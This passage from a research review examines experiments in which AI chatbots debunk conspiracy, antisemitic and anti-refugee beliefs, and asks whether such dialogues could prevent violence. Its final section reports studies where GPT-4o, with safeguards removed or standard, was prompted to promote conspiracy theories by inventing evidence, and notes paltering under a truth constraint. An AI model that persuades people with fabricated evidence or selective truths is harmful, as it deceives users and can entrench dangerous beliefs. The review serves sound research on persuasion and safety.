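The chatbot in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* took almost the opposite approach, asking questions instead of supplying facts. It worked no better than reflection without a chatbot. The study included only people who rated their belief in a theory between 6 and 9 out of 10, which excluded those who were completely certain. Even so, the participants most prone to conspiracy thinking did not change their beliefs on average, and some may have become more convinced.

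The reflection method's designers see an ethical advantage in asking questions, because the person does the thinking and the AI cannot mislead them with invented facts. But reflection also weakened ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that spicy food is good for the metabolism, about as much as it weakened belief in conspiracy theories. A method that lowers confidence in whatever the person is discussing can weaken true beliefs as well as false ones. Factual argument might at least weaken only the false ones, if the facts are right.

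Manner makes more difference to how people feel about their opponents. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel had 1,035 Americans talk with a chatbot. A control group talked about firefighters. The rest discussed gun regulation, the budget deficit, energy policy or the war in Ukraine, whichever they held their most extreme view on, and the chatbot argued against them. It was blunt with some participants. With others it acknowledged their point of view, hedged its own claims and ended each message with the sort of question a good listener asks.

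The listening chatbot and the blunt one both made opinions less extreme, by just under 0.3 standard deviations compared with the control group, with no detectable difference between them. But people who had talked to the listening chatbot felt warmer towards those who disagreed with them, by 0.55 standard deviations compared with the blunt chatbot and 0.23 compared with the control group. They were also more willing to talk to such a person in future than people who had talked to the blunt chatbot (by 0.29 standard deviations), and readier to admit that they might be wrong. The blunt chatbot apparently moderated people's opinions but left them colder towards the other side than the control group, who had talked about firefighters.

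For violence prevention, this change in feelings towards opponents may matter more than the change in opinion, since contempt for opponents is closer to violence than a view on energy policy is. But Hruschka and Appel measured feelings only straight after the conversation. They also chose issues within normal democratic debate, so they did not test whether people would feel warmer towards a group they considered subhuman.

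### Telling people what the AI is for

An honest service would tell its users what the AI is trying to do. The 9.1-point fall in belief after the disclosed version of the dialogue is encouraging, but it comes from only 132 people. After adjusting for starting belief, the disclosed version could be anything from 6.1 points less effective than the standard one to 2.5 points more effective. The researchers estimate a 97 per cent probability that disclosure preserves at least half of the effect, but only a 68 per cent probability that it preserves at least three quarters.

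The wording also made disclosure easier to accept. The introduction that disclosed the aim still included a reminder that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". A sceptical journalist or a fellow member of the movement would not give participants that reassurance when telling them about the aim.

Larger experiments on political opinions have found that transparency can make a chatbot substantially less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. Almost everyone in the unlabelled group had realised it was AI without being told. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue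 for and an order to conceal its goal. Their opinions moved by 6.3 points, and they thought worse of the campaign.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a milder warning, which told people that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48 per cent (37 to 59), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale when the results are pooled in points. Adding which way the AI would argue to the general warning had no detectable further effect. Rand also worked on the conspiracy experiments, so a difference between rival research groups does not explain the discrepancy.

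One possible explanation is the subject. Someone who learns that an AI is arguing for one side of a debate about building more housing has good reason to suspect that it is leaving out sound arguments for the other. That suspicion probably matters less when the AI explains that the flag on the moon seemed to wave because of a horizontal rod, since the rod is a fact whoever mentions it. Orchinik and Rand warn that their result may not apply to conspiracy theories. It may also matter that DebunkBot starts disputing the theory in its first reply, so even participants who weren't warned soon see what it is doing. And the British participants read the order to conceal the goal word for word, which sounds much more sinister than an announcement from researchers.

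The results may not conflict. If disclosure halved the effect on conspiracy beliefs, they would fall by about 5.4 points less, and the experiment with 132 people does not quite rule that out. Until someone runs a larger test, a service that asks for informed consent should expect to lose between none and half of the effect. Extremist beliefs may be a harder case than beliefs about the moon landings, because they mix factual claims with political ones.

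### Who seems to be speaking

If people changed their minds because they thought a machine must be objective, the effect should shrink when they believe they are talking to a human. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* presented the AI to some participants as an "expert", and the effect did not detectably shrink. Conspiracy beliefs fell by about 10 points overall, and other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscientific ones, by about 5. In the expert group, 45 per cent later wrote something that showed they thought they had talked to a person, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

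A more recent paper, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), found that the label does matter. In its experiment, 554 British and American adults who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine discussed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic or, in the control group, the fire department. Belief fell by 7 points when participants thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral.

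This result calls for some caution because Ballot and colleagues dropped 87 people who doubted they had talked to a human, and those who remained may have been more trusting in general. They also had the AI write in a casual, less polite style under both labels, which may have seemed odd coming from a declared AI. They suggest that health is a more personal subject than the Kennedy assassination, and that people have become warier of chatbots. Neither experiment supports the idea that the arguments work because they come from a machine. If anything, they may work better from a human. That would help mentors who use an AI to prepare, but it could also tempt some people to lie about who is writing.

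Persuasion was still greater among people who trusted AI more. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people, the effect was 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average and 17.4 points among those one standard deviation above. People who trust AI may differ in other ways, so this alone does not show that distrust reduces persuasion.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides better evidence because it varied people's trust at random. ChatGPT argued with 2,144 Americans about an economic claim that most economists reject, such as that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. Some participants had first read a warning that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning reduced ChatGPT's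 corrective effect by 28 per cent (16 to 40). Warned participants wrote more and argued back more rather than losing interest.

Most of the effect survived, but these people had read only one short message against ChatGPT, and no friends had encouraged them to distrust it. Members of an extremist movement may have spent years hearing that the state and the technology companies are enemies. A government-funded chatbot would have to overcome that distrust before its facts could persuade them.

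### Differences between believers

Costello and colleagues also looked at whether people are harder to persuade when those around them share the belief. They asked participants how many friends and relatives had said they agreed with the theory. In the quarter of participants with the most agreement around them, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with the control conversation, roughly half the overall effect of 13.1 points. The trend across the whole sample was not statistically significant, so the smaller figure may be chance, but the data are also consistent with the dialogue being considerably less effective for people whose friends and relatives share the belief.

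In the same experiment, the smaller effect among people who considered their theory very important may likewise have been chance. In the 2024 data, the effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation of open-mindedness, meaning willingness to revise beliefs when the evidence changes. However, participants filled in the open-mindedness questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, and some may have described themselves as open-minded because they had changed their minds.

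People who had already heard many arguments against their conspiracy theory changed their beliefs about as much as everyone else. This doesn't fit well with the researchers' suggestion that conspiracy beliefs survive partly because believers rarely meet good counterevidence. If that were so, these people should have moved less. The researchers reply that the earlier arguments may have been the wrong ones. But then people who called those arguments weak should have had the most to gain from better ones, and they moved less than others, by 3.5 points per standard deviation. Perhaps they find most arguments against their theory weak, including the AI's.

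### Belonging, grievance and status

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and the philosopher Dan Williams have argued that many beliefs of this kind are social commitments or signals of loyalty, which people do not hold in order to get the facts right. Costello and colleagues present this view as a rival to their own. By Mercier and Williams's account, a militia member who says that the government is about to confiscate everyone's guns shows the others that he is one of them. Evidence against the claim does not address his reason for making it, and he could lose his friends if he agreed with the evidence. If someone refutes the claim, he can find another that signals the same loyalty.

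The experiments are hard to reconcile with the view that people hold these beliefs only to signal group membership. In the second experiment, nearly a quarter of believers ended below the midpoint of the belief scale after three rounds of factual argument. Beliefs that friends and family shared also weakened, and facts worked much better than stories and appeals to feeling.

But an online survey removes the pressure that is decisive according to the rival view. Nobody from the participants' group was watching, and moving a slider had no consequences for them. The question about friends and relatives measured agreement, not whether anyone would break off contact over a change of mind. Both sides could be right if evidence determines how confident people privately feel and the group determines what they say and do in company. A fair test would have to measure whether people still express their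 doubts when they are back among fellow believers.

Better arguments may therefore not work on people drawn to violence for company or status. Someone who stays in a neo-Nazi group because its members are his only friends might accept every correction from the AI and still go to the next meeting. The human programmes that offered work, training and social contact gave such people something to replace the group, which a tailored message cannot do.

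Some grievances rest on factual errors, but not all do. If a man wants revenge because he wrongly believes that soldiers deliberately bombed a hospital, evidence about what happened might remove part of his motive. If his brother really died in the bombing, there may be no factual error to correct, just the moral belief that the death justifies killing others. Only about 6 per cent of the AI's claims in the first experiment, and 2 per cent in the second, were moral or political judgments, so the experiments hardly tested whether an AI can argue someone out of a justification for violence. In the factless version, appeals to empathy failed to change people's minds about whether a plot had taken place. This does not show that such appeals are useless for dissuading someone from violence, because nobody in these experiments was deciding whether to hurt someone.

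## Beliefs closer to hatred and violence

Arguing about facts with an AI can prevent violence only through a chain of steps. The conversation has to weaken a person's belief, the weaker belief has to reduce their hostility towards the people they blame, the reduced hostility has to make them less willing to support or use violence, and that has to change what they do. McCauley and Moskalenko argue that people's actions often don't match their opinions, so success at one step is not evidence of success at the next.

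| Step | Example of a change | Tests with an AI dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Less sure that Jewish families control world events | Several randomised experiments |
| Attitude | Feels less hostile towards Jews | Several, with mostly small or short-lived effects |
| Intention | Less willing to support or use violence | One, on people who mostly rejected violence already |
| Act | Does not attack anyone | None on violence, one on abusive comments |

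### Theories that blame a people

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder test for persuasive AI than theories about the moon landings. They are centuries old, they often belong to a wider religious or political outlook, and people have killed because of them. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues surveyed 2,432 American adults in January 2025, with roughly equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents. About half, 1,224 people, rated at least one of six such theories more likely true than false. The most widely believed was that powerful Jewish families such as the Rothschilds manipulate world events. The least widely believed, with 267 believers, was that the evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable or exaggerated.

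The believers explained their theory in their own words, and the study then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group had a debunking dialogue with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second, a control group, discussed the pros and cons of working from home. The third had the same conversation as the control group, then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. This message made the purpose of the study obvious but gave no reasons.

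Belief fell by 13.1 points more after debunking than after the control conversation (95 per cent confidence interval 10.5 to 15.7), about as much as in the DebunkBot experiments, and by 9.3 points more than after the bare warning (6.4 to 12.1). The warning therefore accounts for roughly 4 points, and the rest must come from something in the dialogue. Belief fell for each of the six theories, including the claim that Jewish groups are changing the American population to win elections. This claim is a version of the "great replacement", which several mass murderers have cited. Its believers gave very different reasons, and 60 per cent of the distinct claims came from only one participant each, so a leaflet could not have answered them all.

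The dialogue worked somewhat less well on people who believed most of the six theories, and on those who disliked Jews most. These participants most resemble the people a violence-prevention service would want to reach. The team included the three DebunkBot researchers, so the study is not independent confirmation.

Five weeks later, 896 participants returned. Average belief in the debunking group was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 at the follow-up, so most of the fall remained. But belief in the control group had also fallen, which narrowed the gap. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49 per cent of the initial effect survived, based on how well each person's immediate change predicted their change a month later. This method is questionable because it does not compare the randomly assigned groups, and anything that lowered someone's answers on both occasions would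 raise the estimate. A direct comparison of the groups also showed a lasting effect on belief, which is stronger evidence. Even so, the effect seems to have faded faster than in the original DebunkBot study, where belief hardly changed over two months.

### Theories about a shooting last week

Conspiracy theories about political violence can spread before investigators know much, and a language model's training data contain nothing about an event that has just happened. The experiments in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested whether a model can still debunk the theories in those conditions. The first began three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump in July 2024 and included 472 people who suspected a conspiracy. The second began six days after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and included 1,042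 people who suspected one. The researchers put a summary of news reports into the prompt for Google's Gemini, and in the second experiment Gemini could also search the web.

In the Trump experiment, belief fell by 7.0 points more than in the control conversation, and in the Kirk experiment it fell by 7.5 points more, both about half the usual effect. A third group in each experiment read a sheet of 15 checked facts, which lowered belief by only about 1 point relative to the control conversation. In the earlier experiments, a single message answering the participant's own reasons had most of the effect of a full dialogue. These results suggest that answering the individual's reasons matters more than either the facts alone or the back-and-forth.

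Little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so Gemini used fewer facts than DebunkBot had and more often urged caution, asked questions or recommended reliable sources. In 34 conversations about Kirk, it also wrongly claimed that he had not been murdered. These errors did not account for the results, but they would be a serious problem for a public service that tried to calm people after an attack.

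The researchers then tested whether the effect carried over to a new event. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, a Secret Service agent spotted another gunman at Trump's golf course in Florida. Of the original believers, 270 answered questions about this second incident. Those who had been through the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of saying that the truth would be hidden from most people (odds ratio 0.48, interval 0.29 to 0.78). The effect is large, but the sample was small and the researchers had not preregistered the analysis.

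The researchers did register the Kirk follow-up, and its main result was null. After a gunman attacked a Mormon church in Michigan, 872 participants rated conspiracy theories about that attack. The debunking group scored 0.5 points lower than the others, with an interval from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 higher. The researchers suggest this may be because fewer people suspected a conspiracy this time, but average suspicion was still 48 on a 100-point scale, which left plenty of room for it to fall. Belief in general conspiracy claims, such as that small secret groups control world politics, was 3.3 points lower in the debunking group, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned. The registered result deserves more weight than the Trump follow-up, so debunking probably gives little, if any,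 protection against the next conspiracy theory. Both follow-ups measured beliefs about new events, so they do not show whether participants' beliefs about the original shootings stayed lower.

### Does a weaker belief mean less hatred?

Someone can stop believing that Jewish bankers control the world and still dislike Jews. Participants in the antisemitism study rated how favourably they viewed Jews from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Across the whole sample, debunking raised this rating by 1 point, which was not statistically significant. However, most participants started at or above the midpoint, despite believing an antisemitic theory. Among the 266 who started below it, the rating rose by 7.3 points more after debunking than in the control group (3.5 to 11.2), and by 6.1 points more than after the bare warning.

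This is the best evidence so far that correcting a false belief can reduce hostility. Rabb and colleagues conclude that conspiracy theories help to cause prejudice against Jews. That is plausible, because the group that read only the warning had the same reason to give a respectable answer. But 266 people divided among three groups is a small sample. The 7.3-point rise was a quarter of the group's average starting rating, so that rating was about 29 and the typical member still viewed Jews unfavourably afterwards. A month later, a direct comparison between the groups no longer found a significant difference in attitude. The small sample or a return to old feelings could explain that.

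Facts were less persuasive in a study of attitudes towards refugees. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) compared a debunking dialogue with three others: an interview about the participant's own views, a conversation meant to evoke empathy, and a roleplay in which the participant imagined fleeing home and described each stage. The roleplay raised British participants' support for helping refugees by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a chat about cats and dogs. Debunking raised it by 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. In Kenya, debunking had a clearer effect of 6.9 points, but the roleplay raised support by 12.6.

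The roleplay ran for twelve rounds and debunking for six, which may explain part of the roleplay's advantage, although it remained ahead after adjusting for conversation length. Participants became more willing to help refugees, but none of the four dialogues changed what they thought of refugees as people, such as how warm or trustworthy they considered them. In a separate British sample, the effects two weeks later were not statistically significant, though the estimates for the roleplay were still positive.

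Deep canvassing, a persuasion method from door-to-door campaigning, also seems to work to some extent when an AI uses it. The canvasser asks about the other person's experiences and tells a personal story, without passing judgment. Costello, Pennycook and colleagues tested this with 1,108 Americans in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants* and found a small immediate reduction in prejudice, of 0.12 standard deviations. Five weeks later, prejudice was still 2.6 points lower on a 100-point scale. Conversations in which the AI told an immigrant's story predicted more change, while purely informative exchanges did not. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern for conspiracy beliefs, where facts accounted for most of the change and stories for very little.

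The largest of these studies found less lasting change. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to talk with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to have no conversation. The model received each person's answers to a questionnaire about moral values so that it could appeal to loyalty or respect for authority when talking to people who valued those most, but it mostly talked about fairness, whatever the person's values. Warmth towards transgender people rose by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. Willingness to take actions such as signing a petition for transgender rights rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

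A week later, none of the effects was reliably different from zero. The estimate for warmth was 1.7 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 4.7, so the effect may have shrunk rather than vanished. Even the immediate results are a little uncertain, because 12.2 per cent of the conversation group left before completing the first questions, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group. If those who left were the most hostile, the average would have risen without anyone changing their mind. On the most pessimistic assumptions about them, only the effect on intentions remains. People who cared most about purity, loyalty and authority changed their opinions less than others.

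Feelings about a group seem harder to change permanently than a belief about a particular event. One likely reason is that people return after the conversation to the same friends, news and arguments, which affect their feelings every day. A single session is therefore a poor model for a prevention service, whatever its content.

### Support for violence

Of these studies, only the Kirk experiment asked about violence. After the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how justified people in their own party would be in using violence for political goals, and how justified they would be in using it if the other party won the next presidential election. They also rated whether it was ever acceptable to send threatening messages to the other party's leaders, or to harass an ordinary opponent online until the person felt frightened.

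The debunking dialogue had no detectable effect on support for violence, which averaged 12.1 in the debunking group, 12.0 in the control group and 9.9 among those who had read the fact sheet. These averages are so close to the bottom of the scale that support had little room to fall. The experiment also included few supporters of violence, so it provides little evidence about how they would respond.

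The experiment was also too small to reliably detect a small change in support for violence. Suppose belief in the conspiracy and support for violence had a correlation of 0.2, entirely because the belief increased support for violence. The dialogue lowered belief by 0.37 standard deviations, so support for violence would have fallen by about 0.07 standard deviations (0.2 × 0.37). Detecting that change reliably would take about 2,900 people in each group, but the experiment had 530 believers in the debunking group and 257 in the control group, enough to detect a change of about 0.2 standard deviations. The null result is therefore compatible both with no effect and with the small effect that a weak link between belief and support for violence would produce.

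### From talk to behaviour

The closest test of whether an AI conversation changes hostile behaviour comes from the discussion site Reddit. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked openly with the moderators of seven communities. They invited people to talk with a chatbot about their online behaviour if moderators had removed their comments and software had also classed those comments as toxic. About one in eight accepted, 893 people, without payment. Some went into a control group that had no conversation.

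The first chatbots asked people why they had written the offending comment, and many answered defensively. Later versions asked what makes an online conversation productive, or asked about something the person was not proud of. Of the people who replied to these versions, 34 per cent reflected on their own conduct and 11 per cent were hostile. Some wrote about loneliness or their upbringing, and some promised to do better.

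Foote and colleagues found no significant difference from the control group over the next four weeks in how toxic people's comments were, how many of those comments moderators removed, or whether Reddit suspended the accounts. Pooling all the versions did not change this. People with the most toxic histories tended to have the most hostile conversations, so those who reflected may have posted little abuse to begin with.

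Foote and colleagues' results may not apply to violence, which is very different from rude comments, or to today's models, which far surpass the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used in the study. The study also did not measure attitudes, so nobody knows whether the chatbots failed to persuade people or persuaded them without changing their habits. Several participants said they already knew their behaviour was wrong, and one enjoyed venting "from the safety of a keyboard". This suggests they acted out of habit, which an argument can do little to change if the person already agrees with it. A good conversation can also be misleading, since anyone who read only the transcripts would have thought many of these people were about to change.

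No published trial appears to have tested an AI dialogue on people selected because they endorse violence or belong to an extremist group, and none appears to have measured violence as an outcome. The AI persuasion results described so far all come from people who answered a survey, visited a website or used a discussion forum. Some of them may have been extremists, but the researchers did not recruit them for that reason or report on them separately.

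Finding the right people is part of the problem. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) notes that software for identifying people at risk produces many false alarms, and that most of it classifies single posts rather than the people who write them. Researchers would also have to decide what to do if a participant reveals a plan for violence, and whether they may leave a control group of potentially dangerous people without help.

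### How many people a trial would need

A trial that counted violent acts would have to be enormous. Imagine that 1 in 1,000 people in some at-risk group would commit violence within a few years, and that a dialogue halved this risk. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the dialogue (0.001) and p₂ the risk with it (0.0005). The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. This gives about 47,000 people in each group, or 94,000 in total.

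The trial has to be this large for enough participants to commit violence that the groups can be compared. At that size, about 47 people in the control group and 23 or 24 in the dialogue group would commit violence. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of ten or fifteen between counts this small. With 1,000 people in each group, typically one person in the control group and none or one in the dialogue group would commit violence.

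| Risk without the dialogue | Reduction in risk | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Half | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Half | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | A quarter | 220,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | A tenth | 1.5 million |

Assuming that a short conversation halves the risk is generous, given how little even attitudes changed in these studies. The figures also hold only if researchers learn of every violent act. If police records captured only half of them, the trial would need about twice as many people. A prevention chatbot offered by CAPRI, a French organisation, has about 50 users a month, according to GNET. At that rate, recruiting 94,000 people would take more than 150 years.

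Under the same assumptions, preventing one act of violence would take 2,000 conversations, 1,998 of them with people who would never have been violent. If the dialogue angered or humiliated one of those 1,998 into violence, the benefit would disappear, and a trial too small to detect the benefit would also miss the harm. Nobody has evidence that this happens, but an operator cannot rule it out by pointing to average belief scores, because they would still fall.

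### What could stand in for violence

Trials that measure attitudes need far fewer people than trials that measure violence. Crabtree and colleagues used a sample of about 3,100 people, which was large enough to detect an effect as small as a tenth of a standard deviation. Bashardoust and colleagues estimate that about 200 people in each group would be enough to confirm the roleplay's effect on policy views after two weeks. Researchers therefore have good reason to measure something more common than violence, as long as changing it also changes the risk of violence.

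A correlation between a belief and violence doesn't show that changing the belief would reduce violence. Doctors once gave heart patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign, until a large trial found that patients given the drugs were more likely to die. Conspiracy belief is a weak substitute for measuring violence, because it predicts violence poorly and nobody has shown that lowering it reduces violence. Warmth towards the hated group is a somewhat closer measure, but many people dislike a group without wanting to harm its members.

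Support for violence is a better candidate if researchers recruit people who already express it. They could screen a large survey panel for people who say violence is justified, much as Rabb and colleagues screened for antisemitic beliefs. If 5 per cent qualified, screening 8,000 people would yield 400, enough to detect an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. This would be an obvious and affordable next experiment. It would need safeguards against joking and careless answers, since a few people who click at random can make up a large part of a rare group. Researchers could remove many such answers by asking the question twice, some days apart, and keeping only people who answer consistently. Even so, people who say they support violence are very unlikely to commit any.

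Observable behaviour avoids some of these problems. Researchers could record, with consent, whether someone keeps posting threats, stays in a violent group's online channels or keeps attending its meetings. These acts are common enough to study. If 20 per cent of a control group posted threats and a dialogue halved that, about 200 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Threats and membership are also more directly connected to violence than opinions are. However, some people might move to a channel that the researchers cannot see.

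For a chatbot meant to put people in touch with human helpers, the most practical outcome to measure may be whether people contact them. A trial could randomly offer visitors either a conversation with the chatbot or a plain page with a telephone number, then count how many speak to a counsellor and how many are still in touch three months later. An operator could start such a trial now, without asking anyone about their beliefs. The trial's value for preventing violence would depend on how well the counselling works, which is uncertain. Researchers could also study people in prison or on probation for extremist offences, because their risk is higher and the authorities already record new arrests, but there are few of them.

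## The same method used to promote conspiracy theories

Changing a few words in the system prompt can turn a chatbot that debunks conspiracy theories into one that promotes them, so anyone who builds a tool to weaken dangerous beliefs also has to ask how well it would strengthen them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both uses in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The team included the three DebunkBot researchers and staff of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The experiments covered only conspiracy theories and did not include attempts to persuade participants to support extremism or violence.

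### Starting from doubt

The DebunkBot participants already believed their theories. That suits a test of debunking but not a comparison with promotion, because a belief rated 85 out of 100 can fall by 85 points but rise by only 15. Testing debunking on believers and promotion on sceptics would not solve the problem. The two groups differ in many other ways, so a difference between the effects might come from the people rather than the arguments.

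Costello and colleagues therefore asked each participant for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model screened out descriptions that expressed firm belief or disbelief, and the analysis kept only people who then rated the theory between 25 and 75. The average starting rating in Study 1 was 55, so ratings had almost as much room to rise as to fall. Software randomly assigned participants to a promoting or a debunking dialogue of up to ten messages, so the two groups differed at the start only by chance.

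The experiment had no control group because belief had barely changed in the control conversations of earlier experiments. If ratings would have risen by a point or two anyway, the results slightly overstate the effect of promotion and slightly understate the effect of debunking. The difference between the two groups after the conversation does not depend on whether ratings would have changed anyway.

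The design does not test committed believers or committed sceptics, so it cannot show whether a promoting dialogue would harden someone who is already convinced or win over someone who thinks the theory is nonsense. A violence-prevention service mostly wants to reach people who have made up their minds, whereas a recruiter can do well with undecided people, so equal effects on the undecided would help the recruiter more. An earlier version of the paper also reported that, in each of the first three experiments, debunking was weaker relative to promotion among participants who were more inclined to believe conspiracy theories in general.

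### Similar effects in both directions

Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, that FAR.AI had trained further to remove nearly all its safeguards. The prompt allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. Promoting a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points and debunking one lowered belief by 12.1, so two groups that had started at the same level of belief ended about 26 points apart. The difference in size between the two effects was small enough to be due to chance.

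Study 2 repeated the experiment with the standard GPT-4o that any software developer could use. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. The standard model argued for the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations meant to promote it, the same share as the model without safeguards, and belief rose nearly as much.

| Experiment | Rise after promoting (95% interval) | Fall after debunking (95% interval) | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
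|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: safeguards removed | 13.6 (12.2 to 15.1) | 12.1 (10.1 to 14.1) | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Study 2: standard model | 11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) | 12.9 (10.8 to 15.0) | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Study 3: truth constraint | 4.6 (2.5 to 6.6) | 11.0 (8.7 to 13.3) | 5.9% | 4.0% |

One participant in Study 2 was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft ("chemtrails") to control people's behaviour, and rated the idea at 49. GPT-4o endorsed the theory and made up evidence for it. By the end, the participant rated it at 99 and was writing that people needed to stand up to those in power. Very few participants moved that far. A typical participant went from a little above the midpoint to the sixties, which is closer to thinking the theory might have some truth to it than to being convinced.

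Very large changes were more common after debunking. In Study 1, 16 per cent of the debunking group moved by at least 40 points in the intended direction, compared with 7 per cent of the promoting group. Costello and colleagues think this difference may reflect an advantage for the truth. Some of the difference may only reflect the scale, because participants started at 55 on average, which left more room to fall than to rise. A 40-point rise was possible only from 60 or below, and a 40-point fall only from 40 or above.

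Participants liked the promoting AI better. In Study 1 they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI, and scored it higher for giving them new information (6.15 compared with 5.14 out of 10). They also found it more collaborative and no more biased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but more after promotion (0.52 compared with 0.37 points on a seven-point scale). These preferences would make sense if people had picked theories they found half credible, because the debunking AI then had to contradict them.

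The paper is inconsistent about which AI participants rated more highly. According to one sentence that pools the experiments, it was the debunking AI, but the Study 1 averages, the Study 2 effect sizes, the abstract and the discussion all favour the promoting AI. That sentence probably has the direction reversed, unless results in the fourth experiment went strongly the other way. If the promoting AI is more pleasant to talk to, prevention services are at a disadvantage, because their users have to choose to come back.

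### Corrections and posts

After participants in the promoting group gave their ratings, the researchers told them that the AI might have misled them and checked that they understood. The participants then had a second conversation with an AI, which had the full transcript of the first and rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in Study 1 and 15.4 in Study 2, to 5.8 and 3.2 points below its level before the first conversation. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had reached 99 ended at 10.

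So a belief that an AI has just induced is not especially hard to correct, and the researchers seem to have repaired the harm they did. A recruiter's targets would not get the same correction. The researchers had supplied the misleading AI themselves, and they disowned it and corrected the participants within minutes, before the participants had repeated the theory to a friend or looked for more. Outside an experiment, usually nobody else knows that the conversation took place. Because the researchers corrected everyone right away, they could not measure how long the induced beliefs would have lasted. They are unlikely ever to measure this directly, since that would mean leaving people deceived for weeks.

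Costello and colleagues also had participants write mock social media posts. Debunking had a large positive effect on what people wrote, while promotion had little effect. Perhaps people whose belief has risen from 55 to 67 are still not sure enough to endorse a theory publicly. If real posts follow the same pattern, AI-promoted theories would spread less than we would expect from the belief ratings. But writing a post that nobody will read has no social consequences, and a recruiter working in private may not need people to post anything.

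### What a truth constraint changes

In Study 3, with 818 participants, the researchers used the standard GPT-4o again but added a truth constraint to both the promoting and debunking prompts. The model had to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" and could not invent evidence, even when arguing for a false theory. Promotion now raised belief by 4.6 points, about a third of its effect in Study 1. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, which was not significantly different from its effect in the earlier experiments.

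To see what had changed, the researchers had another AI system with web access score the accuracy of the model's claims from 0 to 100, and counted anything below 40 as false. When promoting a theory, the standard model made roughly three false claims relevant to it per conversation, compared with fewer than one under the constraint. The constraint restricted the debunking model much less, because 91 per cent of the theories were themselves false by the same test.

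The constraint also made the model change sides. According to the earlier version of the paper, GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in about 15 per cent of the promoting conversations in Study 3. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the model often opened in favour of the theory and ended up against it as it brought in accurate facts. Participants in the conversations where it did not comply lowered their belief by 14.4 points on average. By rough calculation, belief in the other conversations must have risen by about 8 points. On that reckoning, a little under half of the constraint's benefit came from the model switching sides, and the rest from its having weaker arguments. (The earlier version reports a 67 per cent reduction among the conversations where the model did comply, but this does not fit its other figures, which imply a reduction of about a third.)

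An operator who wants to spread falsehoods will leave the instruction out, and Costello and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. It could still restrain a careless operator, and it would restrain a malicious one if developers trained the same tendency into the model. A prevention service seems to lose little by using the instruction, because debunking works about as well with it. But the instruction does not guarantee accuracy. Even with it, the model made about one false claim for every two debunking conversations, and a client who expects officials to lie may stop listening after just one.

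The truth constraint would probably be less effective against extremist persuasion than against conspiracy theories. A story about a plot that never happened eventually needs invented evidence. An extremist recruiter can describe a real massacre accurately and argue that it justifies revenge, and no fact-checker can mark that argument as false. Nobody has tested a truth constraint on this kind of material.

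### Misleading with true statements

When the AI was required to be truthful, its arguments for conspiracy theories still increased belief in them. It made a few false claims despite this requirement, but Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect mainly to paltering, the selective use of true statements.

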